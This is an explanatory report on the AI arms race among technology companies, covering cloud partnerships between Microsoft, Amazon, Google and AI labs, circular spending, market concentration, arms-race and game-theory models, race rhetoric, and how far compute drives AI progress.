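# The AI arms race among technology companies and the effect of cloud partnerships on the pace of development

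## The cloud companies, the AI labs and the contracts between them

The AI arms race is a popular name for the rivalry among technology companies to build the most capable AI models and the data centers that run them. Microsoft, Amazon and Google spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centers for AI. They also finance and supply computing to two independent developers: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019, and by the end of 2023 Amazon and Google had both invested in Anthropic. In a cloud partnership like these, a company that rents out computing contracts to supply it to an AI developer, and usually also invests in the developer and gets the right to sell its models.

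An AI lab is a company, or a division of one, that trains advanced AI models. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at the time of its release. The pace of AI development means how fast frontier models become more capable. This differs from how often companies release products, because a company can release a finished model early without having learned to build a better one.

### What labs use compute for, and why they rent it

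Labs use computing power for training and inference. In training, chips process enormous amounts of text, images and other data to adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it produces. Inference means running the finished model each time someone uses it. Both require data centers, electricity and chips that do many calculations in parallel, often graphics processors (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia. The chips, data centers and electricity are together called compute.

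Training costs come before a model has earned anything, while inference costs grow with its use. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the AI industry, estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on training and research in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between the two that year, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Research includes much more than the final training of a released model. Experiments took most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, so a lab that is short of chips runs fewer experiments as well as smaller training runs. Because users and researchers draw on the same chips, a popular product can slow work on its successor, at least until the revenue pays for more compute.

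An AI data center needs chips, fast networks between them, land, permits, power and cooling. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in April 2024 that models then in training cost close to $1 billion each, and he expected the cost to reach $5 billion to $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. His estimate appears in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the Federal Trade Commission, a US competition agency. Demand for computing power also grew faster than a young company could easily build data centers. OpenAI reports that its computing capacity grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later, enough power for roughly 1.5 million American homes.

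A lab that rents data centers can start work in existing ones without first raising the full price of the buildings and chips, but it takes on a very large bill. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), a study of how AI investment enters the national accounts, describes data centers as probably the largest input cost for labs and as the product for the companies that rent them out.

### The sellers and the buyers

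A cloud company rents out computing power from its data centers over the internet. Hospitals, banks and most startups use these services to store data and run software, and AI is only part of the business. Customers worldwide spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, 55 percent more than a year earlier, according to Synergy Research Group figures reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). Amazon had 26 percent of that market, Microsoft 19 percent and Google 16 percent.

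Each of the three also designs AI chips and builds its own models. Amazon's chips are called Trainium and Inferentia, Google's are Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), and Microsoft's are Maia. In early 2025, labs could use these chips only by renting them from the company that designed them. That has begun to change. Anthropic planned to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

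Google has its own frontier lab, Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models. Epoch AI considers the internal labs at Microsoft and Amazon much less advanced. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google also owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, most of it in its own TPUs. Microsoft and Amazon have bought most of their compute from Nvidia, so they depend on a supplier much as the labs do.

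A cloud company can rent its AI chips to customers, give them to its own lab, or use them in its own products, such as search and advertising. When chips are scarce, it has to choose among these uses. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, so this choice affects how much computing power they can get. Buyers and sellers are no longer entirely separate groups, though. Synergy now counts Anthropic among the ten largest providers of cloud infrastructure, with 2 percent of the market, along with SpaceX, which owns the lab xAI and has 3 percent.

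### The parts of a partnership

The companies keep much of the contract text secret. The FTC used its legal powers to obtain documents from Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic, and its staff described the terms as they stood in September 2024. Some deals have changed since then, and a given contract may not contain all of these terms, but the staff's list is still a good guide to what a cloud company and a lab can exchange.

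The cloud company usually receives either equity (a share in the ownership of the lab) or a claim on the lab's future profits. Equity does not always bring control. Amazon and Google, for example, reportedly held non-voting shares in Anthropic. But a shareholder gains when the lab does well, even if the lab's models outsell the shareholder's own.

A second source of income is revenue sharing. When a customer uses a lab's model through a partner's cloud, both companies take part of the payment. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that Anthropic and OpenAI record these payments differently. Anthropic counts the whole payment as revenue, then pays the cloud company for the compute plus a share of the revenue. Before 2026, OpenAI counted only 20 percent of the payment and did not pay for the compute. A customer who spent $100 would have added $100 to Anthropic's reported revenue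 but $20 to OpenAI's, regardless of what each lab kept after costs. Comparisons of the two labs' reported revenues can therefore mislead.

Exclusivity binds a lab to one cloud company for compute, for sales of its models, or for both. A parity clause, which is milder, lets the lab sell elsewhere but entitles the partner to the same models, with the same features, at the same time. FTC staff found that in at least one partnership, the lab effectively could not release a new model on its own before launching it on the partner's cloud. Such a clause can change a release date without changing how fast the lab learns to build better models.

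Under a minimum-spend commitment, the lab promises to pay a set sum whether or not it uses the capacity. This gives the cloud company predictable demand, which makes a new data center easier to justify. The lab gets a claim on scarce chips but risks paying for ones it does not need. Commitments also raise switching costs, the contractual and technical costs of moving to another cloud company. Some of these costs come from software, because a program written for one make of chip may not run on another.

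Labs also pay less than list price for compute. FTC staff found that some partners' discounts were much larger than certain discounts the cloud companies advertised, but staff had no data on what other big customers had negotiated privately. It is therefore unclear how much of the discount comes from the partnership and how much from buying in bulk.

Finally, the cloud company may obtain the right to access the lab's models, training methods and sometimes source code, and to test them or build products on them. The likely effect on pace depends on how the cloud company uses these rights. The FTC documents show that one company treated its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model became competitive, which would add a developer at the frontier. They also show executives agreeing that it made no sense to pay for both the partner's models and their own. If a company stopped developing its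 own models for this reason, there would be one fewer developer at the frontier.

### Circular spending

When a cloud company buys equity in an AI lab, the lab often commits to a minimum spend on the company's services, and so returns much of the investment as payment for compute. Capacity (2026), a trade publication, describes the same circular flow of money between Nvidia and smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, which use Nvidia's investment to buy its chips.

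Suppose a cloud company pays $10 billion for a tenth of a lab, and the lab commits to spend $8 billion on that company's computing. The lab ends up with $8 billion worth of computing and $2 billion for salaries and other costs. The cloud company records $8 billion in revenue and keeps its tenth of the lab. If the lab's value later triples, the stake is worth $30 billion.

Now suppose instead that the lab pays the whole $8 billion and then collapses, leaving the stake worthless. Compared with making no deal, the cloud company loses its investment, minus the $8 billion repaid, plus whatever it gave up to supply the compute. If the compute cost nothing to supply, the loss would be only $2 billion. But say that the equipment for this contract costs $4 billion and the electricity and staff to run it another $1 billion. How much the company gave up then depends on the state of the market.

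| Situation | Given up to supply the compute | Loss if the stake becomes worthless |
|---|---|---|
| The equipment already stood idle | $1 billion (electricity and staff) | $3 billion |
| The company built it for the lab, and it is still worth $2 billion afterwards | $3 billion ($5 billion less $2 billion) | $5 billion |
| Other customers would have paid $8 billion for the same capacity | $8 billion (lost sales) | $10 billion |

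Circular spending therefore protects the investor best when demand from other customers is weak, and hardly at all during a shortage. In either case, the company can reuse the equipment. One cloud company said in documents the FTC obtained that if its partner defaulted, it could resell the capacity or use it internally. But a lab is most likely to fail when demand for AI in general has fallen, which is also when used AI chips sell for the least. If the lab fails early, part of the $8 billion also never arrives.

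At least one of the cloud companies has said publicly that separate teams negotiate the investments and the spending commitments, but the documents suggest that several companies viewed the two as linked. One put the large cloud commitment first in its list of reasons for the partnership. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues more harshly that an investor that is also the supplier profits from high spending on compute and can then use that spending to justify a higher valuation of the lab, so nobody in the deal has a reason to economize. This is most plausible where the cloud company alone sets the share price, because outside investors who put in cash at the same price have no compute to sell and lose if the lab wastes money.

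The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution that serves central banks, warned in June 2026 that companies often disclose the terms of circular deals poorly and that borrowers may pledge the same asset more than once, as Quartz (2026) reported. These deals affect the pace of AI development mainly by letting a lab obtain compute years before its customers could pay for it, but the lab could lose that compute quickly if investors lost confidence.

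### Few labs and few suppliers

People who complain about concentration in AI may mean that only a few labs can build frontier models or that only a few companies can supply the compute, and the two have different causes.

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, explained why there might be few labs. Training a model is expensive but serving one more user costs little, so the lab with the most users has the lowest average cost and newcomers struggle to catch up. They expected the market for the most capable models to tend toward natural monopoly, in which a single producer can serve everyone most cheaply. Training costs have since risen from the roughly $100 million they cited for OpenAI's GPT-4 into the billions, which supports their argument. But inference has been more expensive than their argument implies. Anthropic spent $2.7 billion on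 it in 2025, equal to 60 percent of its revenue. No single winner has emerged either. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI, the largest of five leading labs by compute, had a little under three times as much as xAI, the smallest.

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI uses 10 to 15 percent of the world total and that the top labs combined probably use less than half. The owners could therefore speed up a favored lab considerably by moving existing chips to it, even before building anything new.

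If OpenAI and Anthropic merged, each would lose a close rival, and the combined lab could hold a model back for testing with less fear that another company would release one first. Vipra and Korinek thought that concentration might have this advantage, because competitive pressure can lead producers to deploy sooner and invest less in safety research. But the merged lab would also have more chips for a single training run, which could speed up capability gains, so the merger's overall effect on pace is uncertain.

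A merger of Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses would leave the number of labs unchanged but give each lab one fewer source of chips. The merged supplier could raise prices or ration capacity, and labs without a partner would probably slow down first. Yet large suppliers also have the money to build ahead of demand, and each has a reason to back a lab so that its cloud can offer leading models. Amazon and Google, for example, financed a competitor to OpenAI. A few rich suppliers can therefore produce more rivalry among labs than many poorer ones could.

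Whether that rivalry is an arms race depends on why the companies spend. In an arms race, each side builds up mainly because the others do, and the spending can leave them all worse off. BIS economists have modeled AI investment as a contest of this kind. Fortune (2026) reported that in their model, stronger competitive pressure raises capital spending, which goes to long-lived assets such as data centers, and lowers the sector's total gain after costs. But companies also build data centers because customers are waiting to pay for them, and the two motives are hard to tell apart from the outside. A second question is whether the partnerships change the pace of development. Answering it requires asking whether OpenAI and Anthropic advanced faster or slower than they would have with compute and money from elsewhere, and how labs without such a partner fared over the same period.

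## What "arms race" means and whether it fits companies

Military scholars define an arms race more strictly than headline writers do. In 1979, the political scientist Michael Wallace limited the term to competition between two or more nations of roughly comparable strength whose foreign and defense policies depend heavily on each other. All of them must be raising military spending abnormally fast, and they must be doing so because of the military competition rather than domestic politics. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation and growth in an arms race at more than 10 percent, sometimes 20 to 25 percent.

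In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), the defense analyst Paul Scharre applied this definition to military AI and found no arms race. By one outside estimate, the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of its budget. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put the share at roughly 1 percent and called the rivalry between the United States and China an "adoption competition".

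The cloud companies' capital spending has grown far faster than 10 percent a year since 2023, so they easily pass the numerical part of Wallace's test. They may still fail the part about causes, because companies, unlike armies, have customers whose demand could explain the spending.

### Richardson's model

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist and Quaker who served in an ambulance unit in the First World War, put the idea of an arms race into equations. In his model, three things change a country's spending on arms. The rival's arms push it up, with a strength k. The burden of its own arms holds it back, with a strength a. A fixed push, g, stands for grievances and ambitions that would remain even if the rival disarmed. If x and y are the two countries' spending, then:

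change in x = k·y − a·x + g

change in y = k·x − a·y + g

Suppose k, a and g are the same for both countries, so x and y are equal. Spending stops changing when g = (a − k)·x, so each country's spending settles at g/(a − k).

If g is 20, a is 1, and the model runs in yearly steps, each country's spending next year is 20 plus k times what its rival spent this year.

| k | Spending in the first four years | Where it settles | Share due to the rivalry |
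|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20, 20, 20, 20 | 20 | None |
| 0.5 | 20, 30, 35, 37.5 | 40 | Half |
| 0.9 | 20, 38, 54.2, 68.8 | 200 | 90 percent |
| 1 | 20, 40, 60, 80 | Never; it grows without limit | Rises toward 100 percent |

When k is above 1, the yearly increases get larger. When it is below 1, spending settles, but a small rise in k can greatly raise the level it settles at. If a build-up counts as an arms race only when rivalry causes most of it, the countries at k = 0.5 are exactly at the threshold and those at 0.9 are far above it.

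For a cloud company, g would stand for its own customers and plans, a for the cost of money and the patience of shareholders, and k for its response to a rival's data centers. We can't tell from a company's total spending how much it is reacting to rivals. A company that spends 200 might have k = 0.9 and g = 20, or it might ignore its rivals (k = 0) and have g = 200. The two motives also amplify each other. At k = 0.9, if customer demand raises each company's g by 20, each company's spending rises by 200.

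For companies, k can be negative. If Amazon builds enough data centers to serve the customers that Microsoft hoped to win, the price of computing falls and Microsoft has less reason to build.

The best way to estimate k is to find an event that affects only one company. Suppose two companies each have k = 0.9 and g = 20, and one loses all its own reasons to build, so its g falls to zero. Its spending drops from 200 to about 95, all of it now a response to the other company. The other company's spending also drops, from 200 to about 105, although it has as many customers as before. If k were zero, the second company would not change its spending, and if k were negative, it would build more to serve the customers that the first gave up. So if companies behaved as Richardson's countries do, one company's restraint would spread to the others.

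Richardson described his arms race equations as an account of what people would do if they did not stop to think. But a lab that considers its next move might treat a rival's pause as a chance to take the lead.

### The security dilemma

International relations scholars study such calculations through the security dilemma, a term John Herz coined in 1950. Robert Jervis defined it in 1978 as a situation in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. The others arm in response, and all of them may end up less secure, even if nobody wanted a war. Scharre adds Charles Glaser's qualification that making a rival less secure is not bad in itself, since it may deter an attack. The harm comes from how the rival reacts, and a state is sometimes right to arm even when it knows the rival will follow.

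*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) describes two versions of the dilemma, then applies similar reasoning to competing firms and to AI development. Suppose two labs are each deciding whether to spend three more months testing a model. Each gains 3 if both test and 2 if both rush. A lab that tests while the other rushes gains nothing.

If a lab that rushes alone gains 4, it does better to rush whatever the other lab does. Both labs then rush and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both tested. This is the prisoner's dilemma. If a lab that rushes alone gains only 2.5, it prefers to test as long as it expects the other to test too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. With these numbers, a lab should test if it is more than 80 percent sure that the other will. At exactly 80 percent, testing and rushing both bring 2.4 on average (0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 0 for testing, and 0.8 × 2.5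 + 0.2 × 2 for rushing).

A promise that each lab can check may be enough to stop the rush in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma the labs need some penalty for breaking it. Dasdan argues that AI development has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma when the payoffs meet certain conditions, but assesses those conditions by judgment rather than measurement.

A government can set limits on competing companies and penalize those that break them, but no one can do the same to two superpowers. Scharre gives the example of stock markets, where high-speed automated trading can make prices collapse within moments. Regulators require exchanges to halt trading when prices move too quickly. Companies also invest in their rivals, as Google has in Anthropic, whereas governments in an arms race do not usually fund each other's weapons.

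### Patent races and growing markets

In a patent race, companies compete to invent something first. The winner gets the exclusive right to the invention for a fixed term, usually 20 years, and the losers get little or nothing. Suppose an invention is worth $10 billion and three equally matched companies each spend $3 billion to find it. Each has a one-in-three chance of winning, worth about $3.3 billion, so entering makes sense. Together they spend $9 billion, when one company might have found the same thing a little later for $3 billion. Like an arms race, a patent race can waste money, but it ends when one company wins.

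Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people, sounds like a prize of this kind. Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that AI has no finish line. They write mainly about the United States and China, but much of their evidence concerns companies. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI said little about its methods, but the release showed other labs that the approach worked, and the Chinese lab DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. Similarly, Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google.

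Arbel and Tokson accept that some leads last. A few countries and companies have led for decades in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips, because these depend on factories and on skills that are hard to write down. AI could become another exception if models grew good enough to speed up research on their own successors, so that a small lead kept widening. Arbel and Tokson doubt that this would last, since they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, take the possibility more seriously and see early signs of it in the work that AI coding agents already do. They also warn that the prospect of a decisive lead could set off a race. A lab that expects the winner to take all will race to be first, even if rivals would catch up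 within months.

In an ordinary growing market, a company builds because customers have placed orders or because it expects them to. *AI and Arms Races*, published by the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a think tank, takes roughly this view of the leading AI companies. It argues that profit drives them and that revenue and market share are the most reliable measures of their success.

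A company can have all three motives at once. A model by Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, for instance, includes both a final prize and earnings along the way. But the motives predict different behavior:

| What happens | Arms race | Patent race | Growing market |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival expands, and the company's own orders do not change | Builds more | Speeds up if close, may give up if far behind | Builds the same or less |
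| A rival drops out | Slows down | Slows down | Builds more to serve the rival's customers |
| A rival makes the breakthrough first | Spends more to catch up | Stops, or turns to another prize | Copies it if customers want it |
| Customers' orders fall | Keeps building | Keeps going until somebody wins | Cuts back |

Simultaneous increases in spending are weak evidence of an arms race, because a surge in orders or a better training method can give every company the same reason to build. Internal forecasts would be better evidence, since orders or projected sales should account for a company's data centers unless it is in an arms race and building some of them because of a rival's plans. Idle capacity could result from either racing or misjudging demand.

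### From weapons to companies

The phrase became common in AI as a warning about weapons. In 2015 prominent researchers wrote in an open letter that if any major military power pushed ahead with AI weapons, a global arms race was "virtually inevitable". Two years later China's government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030, and American officials and executives began to speak of a race for national leadership. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) already included companies in the race, since they were competing for a small pool of talented researchers. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, journalists began to write of an arms race between Microsoft and Google.

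*Mainframes*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), measured how often writers used such language before then. It searched more than 4,000 articles published between 2012 and 2019 in Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs, and counted any description of AI as a contest between governments or companies, including "arms race", "Sputnik moment" and "battle for talent". The number of such articles grew, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015, two years before China's plan, so the later growth came from the greater number of articles about AI. Most writers used the language to explain events. In the United States, the people who most often used it to call for change came from the technology industry, the Senate and the Department of Defense.

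When executives talk about a race in public, they often mean one with China, and they often have a policy in mind. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* collects examples. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook told the Senate that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website against SB 1047, a California bill that would have made companies test powerful models for safety before release. According to the website, the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The following year OpenAI sent the Trump administration its proposals for a national AI plan. The company mentioned China more than 30 times and used the need to beat China as a reason for faster data center construction, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules on training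 data.

Politicians make the same argument. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a May 2025 Senate hearing at which Republican Ted Cruz said that "America has to beat China in the AI race" and Democrat Maria Cantwell agreed that the United States should win. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the senators for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

Companies have also used the race to defend opposite policies. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants to keep advanced chips out of China, and told Axios in *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) that selling them there was "mortgaging our future as a country". Nvidia has argued that America wins by selling its technology to the world. Each position suits the company that holds it, since export controls hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors and cost Nvidia sales. Self-interest does not make either company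 wrong or insincere, and Transformer accepts that some people who speak of the race have legitimate concerns. But if the premise of a race supports both selling the chips and banning their sale, it cannot settle which policy is right.

### The case against the phrase, and the reply

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, who were early critics, distinguished two dangers that people often confuse. A real race to develop AI could tempt developers to cut corners on safety and raise the risk of conflict. Describing AI development as a race could do similar harm even if no race existed. They wanted researchers to describe the development of powerful AI in ways that encourage collaboration.

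Heather Roff, a Cambridge researcher, objected to the military comparison itself. In a 2019 essay quoted in *Dealing realistically with the artificial intelligence revolution* (Mecklin, 2019), she wrote that countries were competing in research and adoption across whole economies, and that this "is not really an arms race". If governments treated it as one, she argued, they might adopt policies that made a real conflict more likely. Scharre agreed that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile. He also advised governments to stop talking about an AI arms race because the talk could encourage other countries to take shortcuts in testing.

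Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in a 2025 paper on the rhetoric of the race, which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes at length. He argued that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that the stronger versions of the race story come almost entirely from the West. He called the US–China race for global dominance largely "a fiction". Transformer supports this by citing China's AI+ Initiative, the country's most comprehensive AI strategy, which focuses on spreading AI through industry and does not mention AGI. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues also concluded that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. China could change course, though, and the heads of several Chinese AI companies have said they are pursuing AGI.

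These objections are much stronger against a race between states than against one between companies. Scharre's evidence is that military AI budgets are small, which has no bearing on what Microsoft or Google spends. Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks the actual race to AGI is between companies, most of them American. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant that some people believe a race to AGI has begun but do not think one is under way.

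Several critics believe that talk of a race helps to create one. Arbel and Tokson write that the metaphor "manufactures" a security dilemma, because each country sees the other's faster investment as a threat and as proof that the race is real. Whether the same is true of labs depends on which version of the dilemma they face. In the stag hunt described earlier, if race talk lowered each lab's confidence in the other from 90 percent to 70 percent, both would switch from testing to rushing. In the prisoner's dilemma, the talk would change nothing because they would have rushed anyway. A critic who blames the rhetoric therefore assumes that the labs would hold back if they trusted each other.

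None of these critics tests this with an experiment, and CSET measured how often people used the language, not what effect it had. The most direct evidence is an anecdote that Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer about a meeting in Shanghai. The meeting took place just as the US government published its 2025 AI plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said that this made it very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. Rhetoric in one country could plausibly weaken moderates in another this way, but the anecdote does not show that any lab sped up. An experiment could give managers the same decision about a product launch, describe it to some as a race and to others as ordinary competition, and compare their choices.

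Defenders of the phrase can reply that the pressure is real whatever people call it. A 2026 Hoover Institution working paper describes two "barely controlled" AI races, one between the superpowers and another among about five companies, or perhaps only two. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh themselves wrote that the rhetoric reflected real shifts in strategy. In TIME in 2023, the researcher Katja Grace described the fear that keeps such a contest going: if a careful lab pauses, a more reckless one may take its place.

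Labs do react to each other. According to Arbel and Tokson, Meta reportedly set up engineering "war rooms" to work out how DeepSeek had built R1. In Richardson's terms, this suggests a k above zero for research, but it isn't evidence that Meta built more data centers in response. Developers can also rush for reasons other than a rival. Scharre describes the V-22 Osprey, a military aircraft that can take off like a helicopter. Its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The program's manager said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than finishing the tests. AI labs also have investors and launch dates, so a hurried release is weak evidence of an arms race.

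The dispute matters most for regulation. *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports the historian Niall Ferguson's argument that rivalry with China largely explains why the United States lets its own companies race unregulated. He therefore thinks the two countries must reach an agreement before anyone can control the companies. Ó hÉigeartaigh's account suggests an easier remedy. If the leading competitors are mostly American companies racing each other, the US government already has the authority to restrain most of them, but fear of China stops it from doing so.

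## How far compute sets the pace, and who holds it

The compute supplied by a cloud partnership can speed up AI development only if more compute leads to better models. Researchers have strong evidence that it does, but they are much less sure how much of recent progress compute explains, because labs have also found better methods over the same years.

### Scaling laws

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes and recorded the loss of each, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text. The loss fell along a smooth curve as they added compute. Researchers call a regular relationship of this kind a scaling law. The survey *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026) gives the law for training compute, C, as a power law with an exponent of about 0.05:

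loss is proportional to C^(−0.05)

If a lab uses ten times as much compute, the loss falls to 10^(−0.05), or 89 percent, of its original value. Another tenfold increase takes it to 79 percent. Halving the loss would take 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute. A lab that adds the same number of chips every year therefore improves more and more slowly. To keep up a steady pace, it has to keep multiplying its compute, which is why researchers track growth rates.

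Training compute is roughly six times the number of weights in the model times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. Kaplan's results favored training very large models on fairly little text. In 2022 a team at DeepMind found that model size and the amount of text should grow in about equal proportion, so a lab with 100 times the compute should train a model ten times as large on ten times as much text. Many existing models had been trained on too little text for their size, and labs could get better results from the same chips by training smaller models on more text.

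Customers care about what a model can do, not about its loss. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared training compute with scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Among models from the same developer and period, ten times the compute raised the log-odds of a right answer (the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones) by 0.79. At that rate, a model that scores 50 percent would score about 69 percent with ten times the compute, 83 percent with a hundred times and 91 percent with a thousand times.

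### How fast compute and efficiency grow

The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Training costs have grown more slowly, about 3.5-fold a year, because each dollar spent on chips buys about 1.5 times as much performance as it did the year before. Epoch AI estimates that training runs are also lengthening by a factor of 1.4 a year and will reach nine months, the longest that makes economic sense, around 2027. Few labs have disclosed the compute behind their models since early 2025, so the recent part of the trend is less certain.

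Researchers measure improvements in methods by how much compute they save. If a lab needs 100 units of compute to reach some level of capability this year and 20 units next year, its efficiency has grown fivefold. The gain can come from better algorithms or better training data. Anson Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published by Epoch AI in February 2026, reviews the evidence on these gains. It draws on work by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, by Scher, and by Ho and colleagues, including *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many tests on one scale of capability.

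| Estimate | Method | Efficiency gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Mainly a statistical model | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) | Statistical model | 3× | 2× to 40× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Statistical model on the combined scale | 6× | 2× to 50× |
| Scher (2025) | Cheapest model at each capability level | 20× | 2× to 200× |
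| Ho's best guess (2026) | Judgment, including later stages of training | 10× | 2× to 50× |

The statistical models fit an equation to the compute, capability and release date of many AI systems. Ho's 2024 version wrongly assumed that all labs had equally good methods at any given time, and Whitfill has argued that the true growth could be up to nine times slower.

Scher's method is to pick a level of capability and see how quickly the least compute that any model needed to reach it falls. With few models to compare, this can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 244 million-fold in a year. A more careful use of the method, in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, still depends on the weight its author chose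 to give each capability level. (MIRI is a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI.)

### How progress divides between them

Suppose that progress depends on compute multiplied by efficiency. If compute grows fivefold in a year and efficiency threefold, a lab advances as much as it would with 15 times the compute and no new methods. Compute accounts for 59 percent of that growth on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling counts the same. At this rate, one extra doubling of training compute would put a lab ahead by about three months of ordinary progress.

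| Efficiency gain per year | Compute's share of progress | Lead from doubling compute once |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 70 percent | 3.6 months |
| 3× | 59 percent | 3.1 months |
| 10× | 41 percent | 2.1 months |
| 50× | 29 percent | 1.5 months |

A cloud partner that doubles a lab's compute once gives it a lead of a few months. It helps far more by letting the lab's compute keep growing fivefold a year. If that growth stopped, a lab whose efficiency tripled each year would advance at 41 percent of its former pace.

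Mertens and colleagues give compute a larger role, attributing 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier to it. They calculate that growth in compute alone could explain all of the improvement in the best scores. Methods shared across the field made training 7.5 times as efficient between early 2023 and late 2024, but the compute behind the top model rose nearly 5,000-fold. The efficiency gain works out to about 3.5 times a year, close to the lower estimates above.

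That jump, from Meta's Llama 2 70B (July 2023) to OpenAI's GPT-4.5 (February 2025), is probably too large. GPT-4 was already available when Llama 2 came out and was stronger, so the comparison starts below the frontier. At Epoch AI's fivefold yearly rate, frontier compute would have grown only about 13-fold in those 19 months. With that growth and the same 7.5-fold gain in shared methods, compute's share would be about 56 percent.

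Methods matter more further from the frontier. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a low fixed score on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold over the period Mertens and colleagues studied. Extra chips therefore help a lab more when it is trying to build the world's best model than when it is trying to match last year's.

All these estimates assume that a better method helps equally at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, casts doubt on this with experiments comparing the transformer with the older LSTM design. A modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10^15 calculations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extended to 10^23 calculations, the gain exceeds 20,000-fold. Most of it comes from the switch to transformers and the 2022 correction to the balance of model size and text. Labs may therefore have gained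 much of their measured efficiency by using these two ideas at larger scales instead of finding new ones. But the largest experiment used about 10^18 calculations, so the 20,000-fold figure is an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude.

An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme version, in which better methods help only up to a limit set by compute. If compute is 100, raising the quality of methods from 10 to 100 increases capability tenfold, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing until compute grows too. Crediting a fixed share of progress to compute would then make no sense, and a lab cut off from new chips would eventually stall however clever its researchers were. The appendix also gives a less gloomy reading, in which labs may have found methods that suit large scales because they expected to keep scaling up.

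The best evidence against a tight link between compute and progress comes from recent gains. Ho points out that models improved in the year before his review without much growth in training compute, which he thinks better data explains more easily than scale does. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) also find that gains increasingly come from work after initial training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer. That longer computation also needs chips, so part of the demand has moved from training to inference.

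### Research, training runs and inference

Better methods also take compute to find. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A lab can discover this only by running large experiments. Other ideas are useful only in large models. For example, reasoning training would probably have been wasted on GPT-2, OpenAI's small model of 2019.

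Labs other than OpenAI also put most of their research compute into experiments rather than final training runs, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic spent about 60 percent of its 2025 compute budget on research and training. OpenAI spent about half of its budget on them that year, a smaller share than in 2024.

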